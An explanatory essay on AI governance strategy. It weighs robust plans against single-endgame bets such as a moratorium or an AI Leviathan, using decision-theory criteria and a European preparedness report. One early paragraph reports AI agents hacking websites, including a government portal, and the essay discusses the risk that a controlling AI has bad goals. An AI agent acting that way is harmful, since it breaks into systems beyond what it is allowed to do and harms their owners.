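# Robust Strategy or a Bold Bet on One AI Endgame

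## Two ways to plan for advanced AI

AI strategy is the branch of AI governance that deals with the long run. It covers what state of affairs would make advanced AI safe to live with, and what governments, companies and funders should do now to bring it about. Most of these decisions, such as what a government puts in a licensing law or which research groups a foundation funds, have to be made before anyone knows how hard the most capable systems will be to control, how soon they will arrive, or whether rival states will cooperate over them.

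Planners approach advanced AI in two broad ways. Some look for measures that would work acceptably well however the future turns out. Others pick a single end state, such as a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development or one internationally controlled AI project, and put nearly everything into reaching it. Opinions vary widely within this divide. Maas's *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* lists fourteen positions and leaves room for a fifteenth. They range from helping a chosen contender win the race to build the technology to delaying it or never building it.

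Planners still face this choice in late 2026. Software agents made by OpenAI have hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other developers have reported similar incidents, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump told fellow leaders that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, a day after Canada's prime minister called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Yet Trump and President Xi also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips the same week. That week's news could support both a planner who hopes for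 a treaty and one who has given up on one.

### The basic terms

An *endgame* is a lasting state of the world in which the risk of catastrophe from AI stays very low. One example is a world where every major state limits the computing power used to train AI and keeps enforcing that limit for generations. A *theory of victory* combines an endgame with an account of how to reach it. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, illustrates the idea with Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, who had much the same endgame for nuclear weapons but quite different theories of victory. Shortly after Hiroshima, Russell wanted a single international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. He proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly to impose disarmament on everyone outside its alliance, with "one or two wars" if necessary. Einstein also wanted a world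 government, but he rejected preventive war and hoped that an offer of federation, and time, would lead the Soviet bloc to join.

Any plan of this sort depends on a *world model*, a set of beliefs about AI, states and institutions. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to bar private companies from work on transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution). He expects the government to spend trillions of dollars on a state-run project instead, starting perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Anyone who plans around this view has to believe that the technology will come soon, that security officials will take it over, and that a government can run such a project competently.

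These beliefs interact, so it is risky to examine them one at a time. Convergence Analysis points out in an earlier post on scenario planning that a short wait for transformative AI, which sounds worse than a long one, might be better if the systems turn out easy to control. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Three guesses about timing and three about the difficulty of safety give nine possible worlds. Kilian and colleagues, whose work the post reviews, used fourteen variables and got more than fifteen million.

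*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the world or the probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes. AI risk fits this description fairly well. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, had incentives to persuade one another. After months of debate and thousands of forecasts, the two groups still had not converged on the AI questions. More discussion may not close this gap, and a funder cannot wait for it to close.

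A *robust strategy* performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, though analysts differ over what counts as acceptable and how to measure it. Winter and Bullock propose one at length. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later, through reporting duties for AI developers, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, better security against theft, and much more hiring of technical staff. They argue that this preparation would be useful whether the future brings Aschenbrenner's state project or decentralisation.

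A *single-endgame bet* is a strategy that puts nearly all effort into one endgame and does badly if that endgame is unachievable or mistaken. For example, a foundation might spend its whole budget campaigning for a treaty to ban frontier AI. Winter and Bullock think such a treaty has "no realistic chance" of becoming law in the near future in the United States or Europe. If they are right and the treaty's prospects don't improve later, the foundation will have achieved little beyond any public awareness its campaign raised.

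Betting on an endgame, in this sense, means concentrating effort on it, not just preferring it. A person can campaign for a ban and also support reporting rules, and Winter and Bullock ask people who favour a ban to do both.

### Three endgames, and how to judge them

Convergence Analysis sets two tests for an endgame. It must be secure, with a negligible risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) over a very long time. It must also keep humanity's options open, so that people do not get stuck in a safe but dystopian, or even mediocre, future. The security test is strict because small annual risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is a constant *p* each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the expected time to failure is 1/*p* years. A risk of 1 per cent a year therefore becomes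 about 63 per cent over a century. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years; even at a thousand, the risk over a century is about 10 per cent. It considers nuclear deterrence insecure, although no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because deterrence works only as long as the nuclear powers behave roughly as rational agents.

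The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every major AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. It must also prescribe action, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The theory of victory as a whole should hold up across all plausible scenarios. Convergence Analysis doubts that any one pairing of endgame and strategy can do that, and expects a robust theory to look more like a set of conditional plans, with different endgames for different scenarios.

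Its first candidate is a *moratorium*, an enforced halt to AI development above a set threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate, has described a severe version: shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improve, track every specialised chip sold, and be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks the rules. A moratorium is secure for as long as it lasts, and it keeps options open, since humanity could lift it once good safeguards existed. But it would be hard to get and keep, because each state has reason to fear that a rival will cheat and gain a decisive advantage. AI also has enormous peaceful uses, so halting it would sacrifice far more than halting bomb-making would have.

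An *AI Leviathan* is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to stop anyone else from building a dangerous rival. The first developer to succeed might set it up alone, or several might create it together. It would solve the moratorium's enforcement problem, but everything would depend on building it correctly, because a mistake might be impossible to fix afterwards. Convergence Analysis suggests that a Leviathan is not worth it if the first such system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without one. That comparison seems wrong, because if the two failures are equally bad, we should compare the chances that each plan goes right. Suppose the chance of bad goals is 30 per cent and the chance of a successful moratorium is 20 per cent. Under this rule we would reject the Leviathan, even though it would have a 70 per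 cent chance of having the right goals. A Leviathan with bad goals may well be the worse failure, in which case its chance of going right would have to exceed the moratorium's by enough to make up for the greater harm.

*Defensive acceleration*, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, aims to keep AI's defensive uses permanently ahead of its offensive ones. Governments would fund work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI safety, reward companies that do the same, and prohibit some offensive technologies. The plan puts no technology off limits forever, so it does well at keeping options open. It is weaker on plausibility because private companies lead AI development and follow profit, and it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence. If the plan also requires states to slow offensive work together, it faces the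 same mutual suspicion as a moratorium. Convergence Analysis thinks it may work better alongside another theory of victory than on its own.

### The two charges

Critics of robust strategies say that they end up with only timid measures. To be chosen, a measure must work tolerably well in nearly all of the futures considered, and large measures rarely do. A worldwide halt would be a serious mistake if advanced systems turn out to be easy to control, and a crash government project to build them would be a disaster if they turn out to be impossible to control. The measures that remain are *common measures*, which help under almost every endgame, such as better security at AI developers. But if avoiding catastrophe takes one very large step, planners who screen options this way will never prepare it and will miss the years in which it was possible. On this view, a robust strategy is itself a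 bet that modest measures will be enough.

Two of Winter and Bullock's own points help the critics. They defend an abandoned US reporting rule by saying that it would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months, and they concede that preparation may at some point stop being enough. They reply that preparation should be "radical", meaning that governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on getting ready, so that they can take stronger action when the need becomes clear.

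Critics of single-endgame bets argue that they fail when their assumptions about the world are wrong. RAND describes policies built on overconfident prediction as "brittle to surprise". A theory of victory usually needs several things to be true at once. If it rests on five independent assumptions, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. When one fails, the loss can go well beyond money, because work towards one endgame may damage another. For example, a field that has backed a single national champion will find it harder to broker a joint international programme later, a tension that Maas also notes.

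Convergence Analysis recommends that planners without a clearly preferable theory of victory favor actions that support several theories, such as raising public awareness. If few or no such actions exist, it says it may be better to "go all in" on one theory or a small compatible group. This rule is sensible but limited, because it depends on whether widely useful actions exist. Critics of robust strategies mostly agree that they do, but argue that a planner could carry out a long list of them and still face a high risk of catastrophe.

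### Decisive, irreversible, unilateral

Arguments about bold action often treat three properties as one. A move is *decisive* if it is large enough to settle or sharply change the outcome. It is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it at acceptable cost. It is *unilateral* if one actor carries it out without the agreement of the others it affects. These come apart in practice:

| Move | Decisive | Irreversible | Unilateral |
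|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide moratorium by treaty | Yes, while it holds | No, the parties can lift it | No |
| AI Leviathan set up by the first developer to succeed | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| AI Leviathan created by agreement | Yes | Probably | No |
| Public release of a capable model for anyone to copy | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

Small moves can also be hard to undo. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a bill. The ban would hardly have settled the future of AI, but it would have closed off choices for years. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban partly because Congress, which passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, would have been unlikely to reverse it.

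The distinction matters because people often treat an objection to one property as an objection to another. Maas, for instance, expresses less affinity for approaches that may call for "far-reaching, hard-to-reverse actions" on limited information, including both a halt to AI development and a *pivotal act*, one large action by one actor that takes the world off a path to catastrophe. Both are far-reaching, but a treaty-based halt needs its parties' consent to begin, and they can end it. However, regulatory regimes tend to outlast their reasons, as Winter and Bullock observe, so a moratorium could be harder to lift in practice than on paper. A halt of Yudkowsky's kind is also consensual only among its members, and a country outside the agreement would experience the airstrike as coercion.

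Reversibility is also a reason against doing nothing. Anthony Aguirre, who argues for keeping AI below the superhuman level, points out that humanity can always decide to build superhuman systems later, but once they exist there is "very unlikely to be any going back". If he is right, a planner who wants to avoid irreversible steps has a reason to support a halt.

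## What makes a strategy robust, and how it is measured

Analysts can measure robustness in several ways, and the choice of measure often changes which strategy counts as robust. A small example shows this.

Suppose a planner is comparing three strategies. The first uses only common measures, the second puts nearly everything into a moratorium, and the third puts nearly everything into an *international monopoly*, in which one internationally controlled body alone may develop the most advanced AI. The planner does not know whether advanced AI will be easy or hard to control, or whether states will cooperate over it or act as rivals, so there are four possible worlds. The table gives each strategy's percentage chance of avoiding catastrophe in each world. The figures in brackets are *regret*, which is how far that chance falls below the best of the three in the same world.

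| Strategy | W1: control easy, states cooperate | W2: control easy, rivalry | W3: control hard, states cooperate | W4: control hard, rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common measures | 70 (5) | 55 (15) | 30 (50) | 15 (0) |
| Moratorium bet | 75 (0) | 25 (45) | 80 (0) | 10 (5) |
| Monopoly bet | 60 (15) | 70 (0) | 20 (60) | 10 (5) |

The numbers are invented only to show how the criteria work, and some are open to doubt. For example, an international monopoly might not do better among rivals than among cooperating states.

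### Four decision criteria

Write *u*(*s*, *w*) for the chance that strategy *s* avoids catastrophe in world *w*. The *expected value* of a strategy is its average result, with each world weighted by its probability *p*(*w*):

EV(*s*) = Σ<sub>*w*</sub> *p*(*w*) × *u*(*s*, *w*)

A planner with no idea of the probabilities might weight all the worlds equally, a rule that goes back to Laplace. The moratorium then scores 47.5, common measures 42.5 and the monopoly 40.

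*Maximin*, a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, needs no probabilities. The planner finds each strategy's worst result and chooses the strategy whose worst result is best:

choose *s* to maximise min<sub>*w*</sub> *u*(*s*, *w*)

Common measures rank first here because their worst result is 15, while the other two strategies can each fall to 10. That five-point difference in W4, a world where every strategy will probably fail, alone decides the choice. The moratorium's 50-point lead over common measures in W3 has no effect on it.

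*Minimax regret*, from Leonard Savage, compares strategies with one another inside each world. The planner works out the regret of each strategy in each world, notes the largest figure for each strategy, and chooses the strategy for which that figure is smallest:

choose *s* to minimise max<sub>*w*</sub> [max<sub>*s′*</sub> *u*(*s′*, *w*) − *u*(*s*, *w*)]

The largest regrets are 45 for the moratorium, 50 for common measures and 60 for the monopoly, so the planner chooses the moratorium. Common measures do badly on this test because in W3 a moratorium would have worked, but a planner who chose common measures would not have tried for one.

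*Satisficing* means looking for a result that is good enough. The planner sets a threshold *t* and counts the worlds in which each strategy reaches it:

choose *s* to maximise the number of worlds in which *u*(*s*, *w*) ≥ *t*

With a threshold of 30, common measures pass in three worlds and each bet passes in two. At any threshold above 30 and up to 55, all three strategies tie. With a threshold of 60, common measures pass only in W1, while each bet still passes in two worlds.

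Which strategy is most robust therefore depends on the metric, and it is not always the cautious one. Common measures win under maximin and with a low threshold. The moratorium wins under minimax regret and equal weights, and the two bets tie for first at a threshold of 60. A rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz scores each strategy by a weighted average of its best and worst results. On these numbers, the moratorium wins when the best result gets more than a third of the weight, so even a planner who gives some weight to the worst case may favor it over common measures.

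A large measure can pass the screening under some criteria, which weakens the objection that robust strategies are always timid. To defend a strategy as robust, a planner therefore has to say which criterion it passes and why that criterion is the right one.

### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method for finding robust strategies is Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it would fail, instead of predicting the future and then looking for the best plan to meet it.

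Their work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, shows the steps. The agency and its constituents began by identifying their goals, options and main uncertainties. The agency's 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycled water use by 600 per cent, but it did not account for climate change. The agency decided that the plan would count as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate.

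The analysts then used a computer model to test the plan in 200 futures. Each one combined different assumptions about the climate, the agency's ability to carry out the plan, and social and economic conditions. The plan failed in about 120 of them.

Next they looked for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the high costs, but only when they occurred together: at least 10 per cent less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 per cent in the amount that seeped into the region's aquifers, and larger climate effects on imported water than the agency expected. This was much more useful to the agency than the failure count, because the agency could now watch for those three conditions.

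The last steps were to revise the plan and compare the versions. In one version, the agency would take the same early actions but check the gap between supply and demand every five years and act if it grew too wide. That change alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included more early work on recycling and storing surplus water for dry years, which left 25 failures. A larger package would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

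Working backwards can also show that a conclusion depends on an overlooked assumption. In 2007 the US Congress debated, and eventually renewed, a law under which the government shared insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money, but both had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. The RAND team varied 17 factors and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed the official conclusion.

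We can apply the same steps to the three AI strategies to see which conditions to watch for each. With a threshold of 30, the moratorium fails whenever states are rivals, and the monopoly fails whenever AI is hard to control. Common measures fail only when both conditions hold.

A conditional plan might do better. The planner could start with common measures, prepare for a moratorium, and pursue one only if states begin to cooperate. If waiting had no downside, this plan would score 75, 55, 80 and 15. Its average would be 56.25 and its largest regret only 15, both better than any of the original three, and its worst case would equal the best worst case among them. But these results depend heavily on the assumption that waiting has no downside. If the chance to achieve a moratorium lasts only a few years, or if achieving one takes a decade of single-minded campaigning, the planner may not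 be able to start late and still have an 80 per cent chance of success in W3. The value of keeping a choice open depends on such facts, which the method cannot supply.

### Drawing up the worlds

These methods often have no fixed rule for making the final choice. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that they mainly help with setting up the decision. Decision theorists usually start from a finished table of actions, worlds and outcomes, but in practice somebody has to draw up that table, and much of the skill is in doing so.

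Helgeson's example is a simplified study of the reservoirs that supply the Boston area. The analysts began with a requirement that the system should have at least a 95 per cent chance of meeting demand in any given year, rather than with a detailed forecast of the region's climate. They then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the system to miss that target. This divided the possible climates into two groups, which Helgeson labels "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists can estimate the chance of each group more credibly than they can forecast the weather of 2070 in detail.

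Helgeson points out that the simplification has drawbacks. "Too Dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a disaster, so the planner can no longer tell these apart. The dividing line also applies only to the plan the analysts started with, because a different reservoir system would fail under different conditions.

The four AI worlds have the same problem. "Rivalry" might mean two states racing each other or a dozen. If the planner splits each rivalry world into these two versions and keeps the same scores, there are six worlds, four of them with rivalry. With equal weights, the moratorium falls from first place to last, at 37.5, while common measures and the monopoly tie at 40. The ranking changes only because the planner has described rivalry in more detail, without learning anything new about AI or states. Maximin and minimax regret would give the same answers as before, because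 the extra worlds contain no new best or worst results. This is an advantage of those two rules, although it comes from ignoring how likely each world is.

### Published comparisons of the measures

Several studies have tested whether such disagreements arise in real planning problems. In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues break each measure into three choices. The analyst decides what to score (the result itself, the regret, or whether the result passes a threshold), which futures to include (the worst, the best, a selection or all of them), and how to combine the scores (for example, by averaging them or measuring their spread).

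They compared ten measures on three water problems. The first was how to expand the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 options and 125 futures. The second was how to operate Lake Como in Italy, where holding back water for irrigation raises the risk of floods. The third was flood protection on an imaginary river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. For each pair of measures, they calculated how often both ranked two options in the same order. The table shows these percentages for three of the measures in this section.

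| Measures compared | Adelaide supply | Como floods | Como irrigation | Delta flood damage | Delta casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Minimax regret and equal weights | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |

The measures agree closely in most of these cases, so the choice of measure does not always matter much. The exception is maximin in Adelaide, where many options had zero reliability in the worst future. Maximin ranked those options as equal while the other measures could still separate them, so much of the disagreement comes from ties rather than reversals. The same could easily happen with AI. If almost nothing works in the worst plausible future, a planner who uses maximin will either have no way to choose or, as in W4, will choose based on a difference of a few points.

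McPhail and colleagues also expect all the measures they consider to rank two options in the same order if one beats the other in every future. The measures are likely to disagree when each option does well in different futures. Rival bets on AI endgames tend to fit this second case because each relies on a different picture of the world, so the measures may agree about them less often than they did about Lake Como.

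McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the problem. A threshold suits a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water. Regret might suit a government worried about spending too much on reservoirs it may never need. Where failure would be severe, they advise planners to choose a more risk-averse measure. That advice seems to fit AI, but it does not settle which measure to use, because they give maximin and minimax regret the same top rating for risk aversion, and the two lead to different choices of strategy in the AI example. They also note that the risk aversion of a threshold count can be anywhere from very low to very high, depending on the threshold.

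Other comparisons reached broadly similar conclusions. In *How should robustness be defined for water systems planning under change?* (2015), which McPhail and colleagues review, Herman and co-authors found that the choice of measure could significantly change which option ranked first, though two regret-based measures tended to agree. Lempert and Collins (2007) got similar results from three approaches. In *How robust is a robust policy?* (2016), Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt tried five measures on European energy policy and advised analysts to use more than one. They found it especially useful to report a policy's average result separately from its spread, so that decision-makers could see how much average performance they would give up for a steadier result.

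### The case for using probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret ignore probabilities, and defenders of expected value object that this wastes information. Suppose the planner gives W4 a 1 per cent chance of being the real world and each of the other three worlds a 33 per cent chance. Maximin still recommends common measures because of their five-point lead in W4. Common measures would then give an overall chance of avoiding catastrophe of about 51 per cent, compared with nearly 60 per cent for the moratorium. Anyone who believed those probabilities seems to have little reason to follow maximin here.

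The philosopher John Broome favours maximising expected value in climate policy, as Mogensen and Thorstad report in *Tough enough?* (2020). He accepts that the evidence does not determine a single set of probabilities, but his advice is still to "do your best with probabilities and values".

Even rough probabilities can narrow a choice. Suppose control is as likely to be easy as hard, whatever states do, and let *q* be the chance that they cooperate. The expected results are then:

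- moratorium: 17.5 + 60*q*
- common measures: 35 + 15*q*
- monopoly: 40

The monopoly is best if the chance of cooperation is below about 33 per cent, the moratorium is best above about 39 per cent, and common measures are best only in the narrow range between. A planner who uses these numbers needs only a view on which side of that range the chance falls, not a precise forecast. But common measures are often close behind the best option. At a 20 per cent chance of cooperation, they trail the monopoly by only two points.

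People who use Robust Decision Making do much the same thing. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what we would need to believe to choose one option over another. An early climate study by Robalino and Lempert, which Mogensen and Thorstad use as their main example, compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. The analysts chose 1,611 plausible futures to represent a much larger set, measured regret, and found the five uncertain factors that mattered most. The combination was the better choice if climate change was at least moderately likely to do serious damage and the economy was at least moderately likely to depart from textbook assumptions about learning and economies of scale. A legislator could use that finding without knowing either probability exactly.

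So the objection is strong against maximin but much weaker against Robust Decision Making, which brings in probabilities at the end. The remaining dispute is about what to do when the evidence allows a wide range of probabilities. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still warns that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. Broome would settle on a best guess, but a policy that is ideal if the guess is right may be very poor under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well.

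Suppose the planner can say only that the chance of cooperation is somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent. We can apply the earlier rules to this range of probabilities, and now each strategy wins under one of them:

| Rule | Common measures | Moratorium | Monopoly | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case expected value | 38 | 29.5 | 40 | Monopoly |
| Smallest worst-case regret in expected value | 9.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | Common measures |
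| Best over the largest share of the range | 14% | 53% | 33% | Moratorium |

The last of these is the *domain criterion*, which the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s and which inspired the RAND researchers. Including probabilities, then, does not by itself remove the need to choose a criterion.

### Is robust satisficing a good rule?

RAND's researchers tend to favour *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the strategy that does well enough over the widest range of plausible futures, or of plausible probabilities. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is a rational way to choose. They think nobody can defend the rule on its track record yet, because the methods are too new and the decisions they inform take decades to play out, so any defence has to rest on argument.

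They find it attractive mainly because the alternatives are weak. Many rules for handling a range of probabilities depend only on one or two extremes of the range. For example, if we choose the strategy with the highest worst-case expected value in the table above, the choice depends entirely on the results when the chance of cooperation is 20 per cent. The results for the rest of the range could be anything without changing the choice, so long as no strategy did worse there than at 20 per cent. It seems better to consider how a strategy performs across the whole range.

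But to say that a strategy does well on "most" of the range, we need a way to measure how large each part of the range is. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a measure brings back the probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out. If the planner treats every value of *q* between 20 and 60 per cent as equally likely to be right, the average is 40 per cent, and the planner might as well have used 40 per cent from the start. Savage made this objection to probabilities of probabilities decades ago.

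One possible reply is that, as some philosophers hold, the rational response to poor evidence is to have an imprecise opinion. On this view no single value of *q* is correct, so measuring parts of the range is not the same as saying how likely each value is to be correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive readers will find this, noting that researchers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests there is a correct value that nobody has found.

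The reply doesn't help if the planner counts futures rather than probabilities, because exactly one future will happen. In the AI example, we can divide each of the four worlds into 100 detailed futures, in each of which a strategy either avoids catastrophe or does not. The moratorium succeeds in 190 of the 400 futures, common measures in 170 and the monopoly in 160. Dividing these counts by four gives exactly the equal-weight averages from the start of this section. A planner who counts futures this way has therefore assumed that they are all equally likely, whether or not the planner says so. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who wrote an influential early paper on robustness in 1972, noticed that their own measure had this property.

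The other half of the rule, settling for "good enough", also needs a defence. The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing to people who meet their options one at a time and would have to give something up to keep searching. That reason doesn't apply to a planner who already has all the strategies to compare. Worse, the rule might permit a climate policy that keeps emissions and costs within acceptable limits even though another policy would do better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that planners could treat robust satisficing as a minimum requirement and then use other criteria to choose among the strategies that meet it, for example by ruling out any strategy that does worse than another in every future.

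They also offer a more original defence, which compares the plausible probabilities to voters. Starr's criterion resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter backs one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter backs every acceptable candidate. In an ordinary election, similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, so the mix wins. If the ballot instead lists two versions of the mix, its supporters may divide 30–30 and the tax wins. Planners face this problem constantly, because they can divide almost any policy into any number of versions. Approval voting avoids it, since most people who accept one version will accept the other.

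This works only if the standard for "acceptable" stays fixed when the list of options changes, and a standard based on regret does not. Suppose somebody adds a fourth AI strategy, a race by a single national champion, with scores of 40, 90, 10 and 5. Its largest regret is 70, so a planner using minimax regret would not choose it. But its 90 in W2 raises the moratorium's largest regret from 45 to 65, while the largest regret for common measures stays at 50. The planner switches from the moratorium to common measures because of an option the planner has already rejected.

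For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold to the regret measures common in RAND's work. RAND's researchers had defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give that less weight, particularly when the danger is a global catastrophe. They argue that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe even if we discovered that nothing could have prevented it. Regret would then be zero, which seems a poor measure of how badly things had gone.

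But their argument does not settle where the planner should set the threshold, and in the AI example a threshold of 30 favours common measures while a threshold of 60 favours the bets. Mogensen and Thorstad see a bigger obstacle. Approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite, but other voting methods need no threshold, and they leave open whether one of those would be better still.

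## The charge that robust strategies are too timid

The charge of timidity is an argument in four steps:

1. Screening for robustness removes any option that does badly in some plausible future.
2. Every decisive move does badly in some plausible future.
3. So only common measures survive the screening.
4. Common measures are not enough to avoid catastrophe.

The first step is wrong as a general claim about robustness. It holds only for planners who reject any option that does badly in even one future. Under several of the usual criteria, a planner could bet on a moratorium even though it does badly when states are rivals. But few planners in AI governance use a formal criterion. They usually ask experts to score a list of options, so it helps to look at what that process keeps and drops.

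### Twenty options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* is a useful test because the Centre, a think tank, explains how it chose its recommendations to European governments. It dates from 2026, and its authors last checked their sources on 23 February of that year. They considered five scenarios:

- **Plateau:** progress slows, and freely available models spread.
- **Big AI:** a few dominant firms control the most capable systems.
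- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete over AI, and safety comes second.
- **Diplomacy:** a serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate safety standards and perhaps pauses in development.
- **Takeoff:** AI systems fully automate AI research, so that each advance speeds up the next.

The Centre began with a longlist of over forty options. Seven staff members independently scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation. They also noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire, said how confident they were in recommending it, and voted for their ten favourites. The Centre kept the twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes.

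The Centre flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about. The flag was only a warning, so serious downsides in a single scenario did not rule an option out.

The Centre's descriptions of five of the twenty options show how uneven their value can be:

| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
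|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified EU capital market | Valuable, less urgent | Critical | Critical | Important | Essential |
| "CERN for AI" | Still valuable | Important | Critical | Critical | Highly valuable |
| Technology to verify AI agreements | Less in demand | Moderate | Essential | Essential | Important |
| AI safety research | Valuable, less urgent | Important | Critical | Highly valuable | Essential |
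| Industries that AI developers depend on | Useful | Most valuable | Important | Helps in negotiations | Less relevant |

An option could therefore survive even if it offered little in one of the scenarios. But none of the twenty descriptions mentions a scenario in which the option would do harm. The Centre may have dropped the options that could backfire, or it may have kept some and left out the warnings. We can't tell which, because the published scorecards don't show the flags.

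A robust plan can include something that is useless in most futures, such as a fire extinguisher, as long as it does little harm in them. The Centre required each option to help in several scenarios, which could exclude a similar AI option, one that does little harm in four scenarios and is vital in the fifth.

### Robustness or tractability?

The Centre says that it preferred "robust, tractable interventions" to options that suit only particular scenarios or are politically difficult. Either preference could have ruled out the bold options.

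The published scores show that political difficulty alone did not exclude an option. Of the nineteen options rated for tractability, five are high, eleven are in the middle and three are low. The three low-rated options are the unified capital market, tax reform to prepare for a fall in revenue from wages, and reduced dependence on other countries for energy, materials and security. All three also have the highest difficulty rating.

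But those are only the candidates that the Centre kept. Neither the report nor its online policy explorer, which credits Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, lists the twenty or more that the Centre rejected. If most of those also had low tractability ratings, tractability could still explain many of the rejections. It may also have influenced the selection indirectly, because evaluators who say how confident they are in recommending a policy will probably consider whether it could pass.

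One obvious omission is a pause in frontier AI development. The Centre recommends building the verification technology that a pause would need, but it does not recommend a pause or a campaign for one. The reason could be that a pause is not robust, since it would sacrifice a lot for little benefit if progress is slowing anyway. It could equally be that a pause would be hard to achieve.

Europe's position is a third possible explanation. Europe hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and the Centre thinks it is unlikely to build systems that compete with the best American and Chinese ones. A pause in Europe alone would change very little. Because a pause does badly on all three counts, we can't tell from its absence which filter removed it. To find out, we would need to see rejected options that are popular but help in only one scenario, and others that are unpopular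 but help in all five.

Some of the options that survived are hardly timid. The proposed "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would be an international research institution with computing power comparable to that of the leading companies. The Centre warns that anything smaller risks having negligible influence. A unified capital market would require all 27 member states to harmonise their insolvency law, supervision and market rules. The Centre also wants Europe to be ready to restrict access to its chipmaking technology, such as the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, if other countries threaten its supply of chips.

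So the claim that only common measures survive is too strong, because some large and expensive measures that aren't decisive also survive. One is the CERN for AI, which isn't decisive because it would study how to make AI trustworthy without controlling what the American and Chinese developers build. A more careful critic could say that no decisive move survives, which is true of this list.

However, the list is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk than it may seem, because the Centre was looking for options that strengthen Europe's position. A planner concerned mainly with catastrophe might have kept a different set of twenty. Some of the options are not common measures. For example, special zones with faster permits for data centres may be robust for European competitiveness, but a supporter of a moratorium could reasonably oppose them.

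Governments may also trim the list further. The Centre warns against choosing only some of the options, because they depend on one another. A CERN for AI, for example, needs the computing power that the special zones are meant to attract. But the Centre also labels some options "Quick Wins", meaning that they have high tractability, high urgency and no more than moderate difficulty. If high urgency means the top rating, only two of the twenty options qualify, AI-powered cyber defence and safety research. A government could do only those two and announce that it had a robust AI strategy.

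That would be timid, but robustness would not be the cause. A bet on a single endgame faces the same political obstacles, and they are usually worse. Ignoring tractability lets planners include bolder options but doesn't make those options easier to carry out.

### Measures that rival camps agree on

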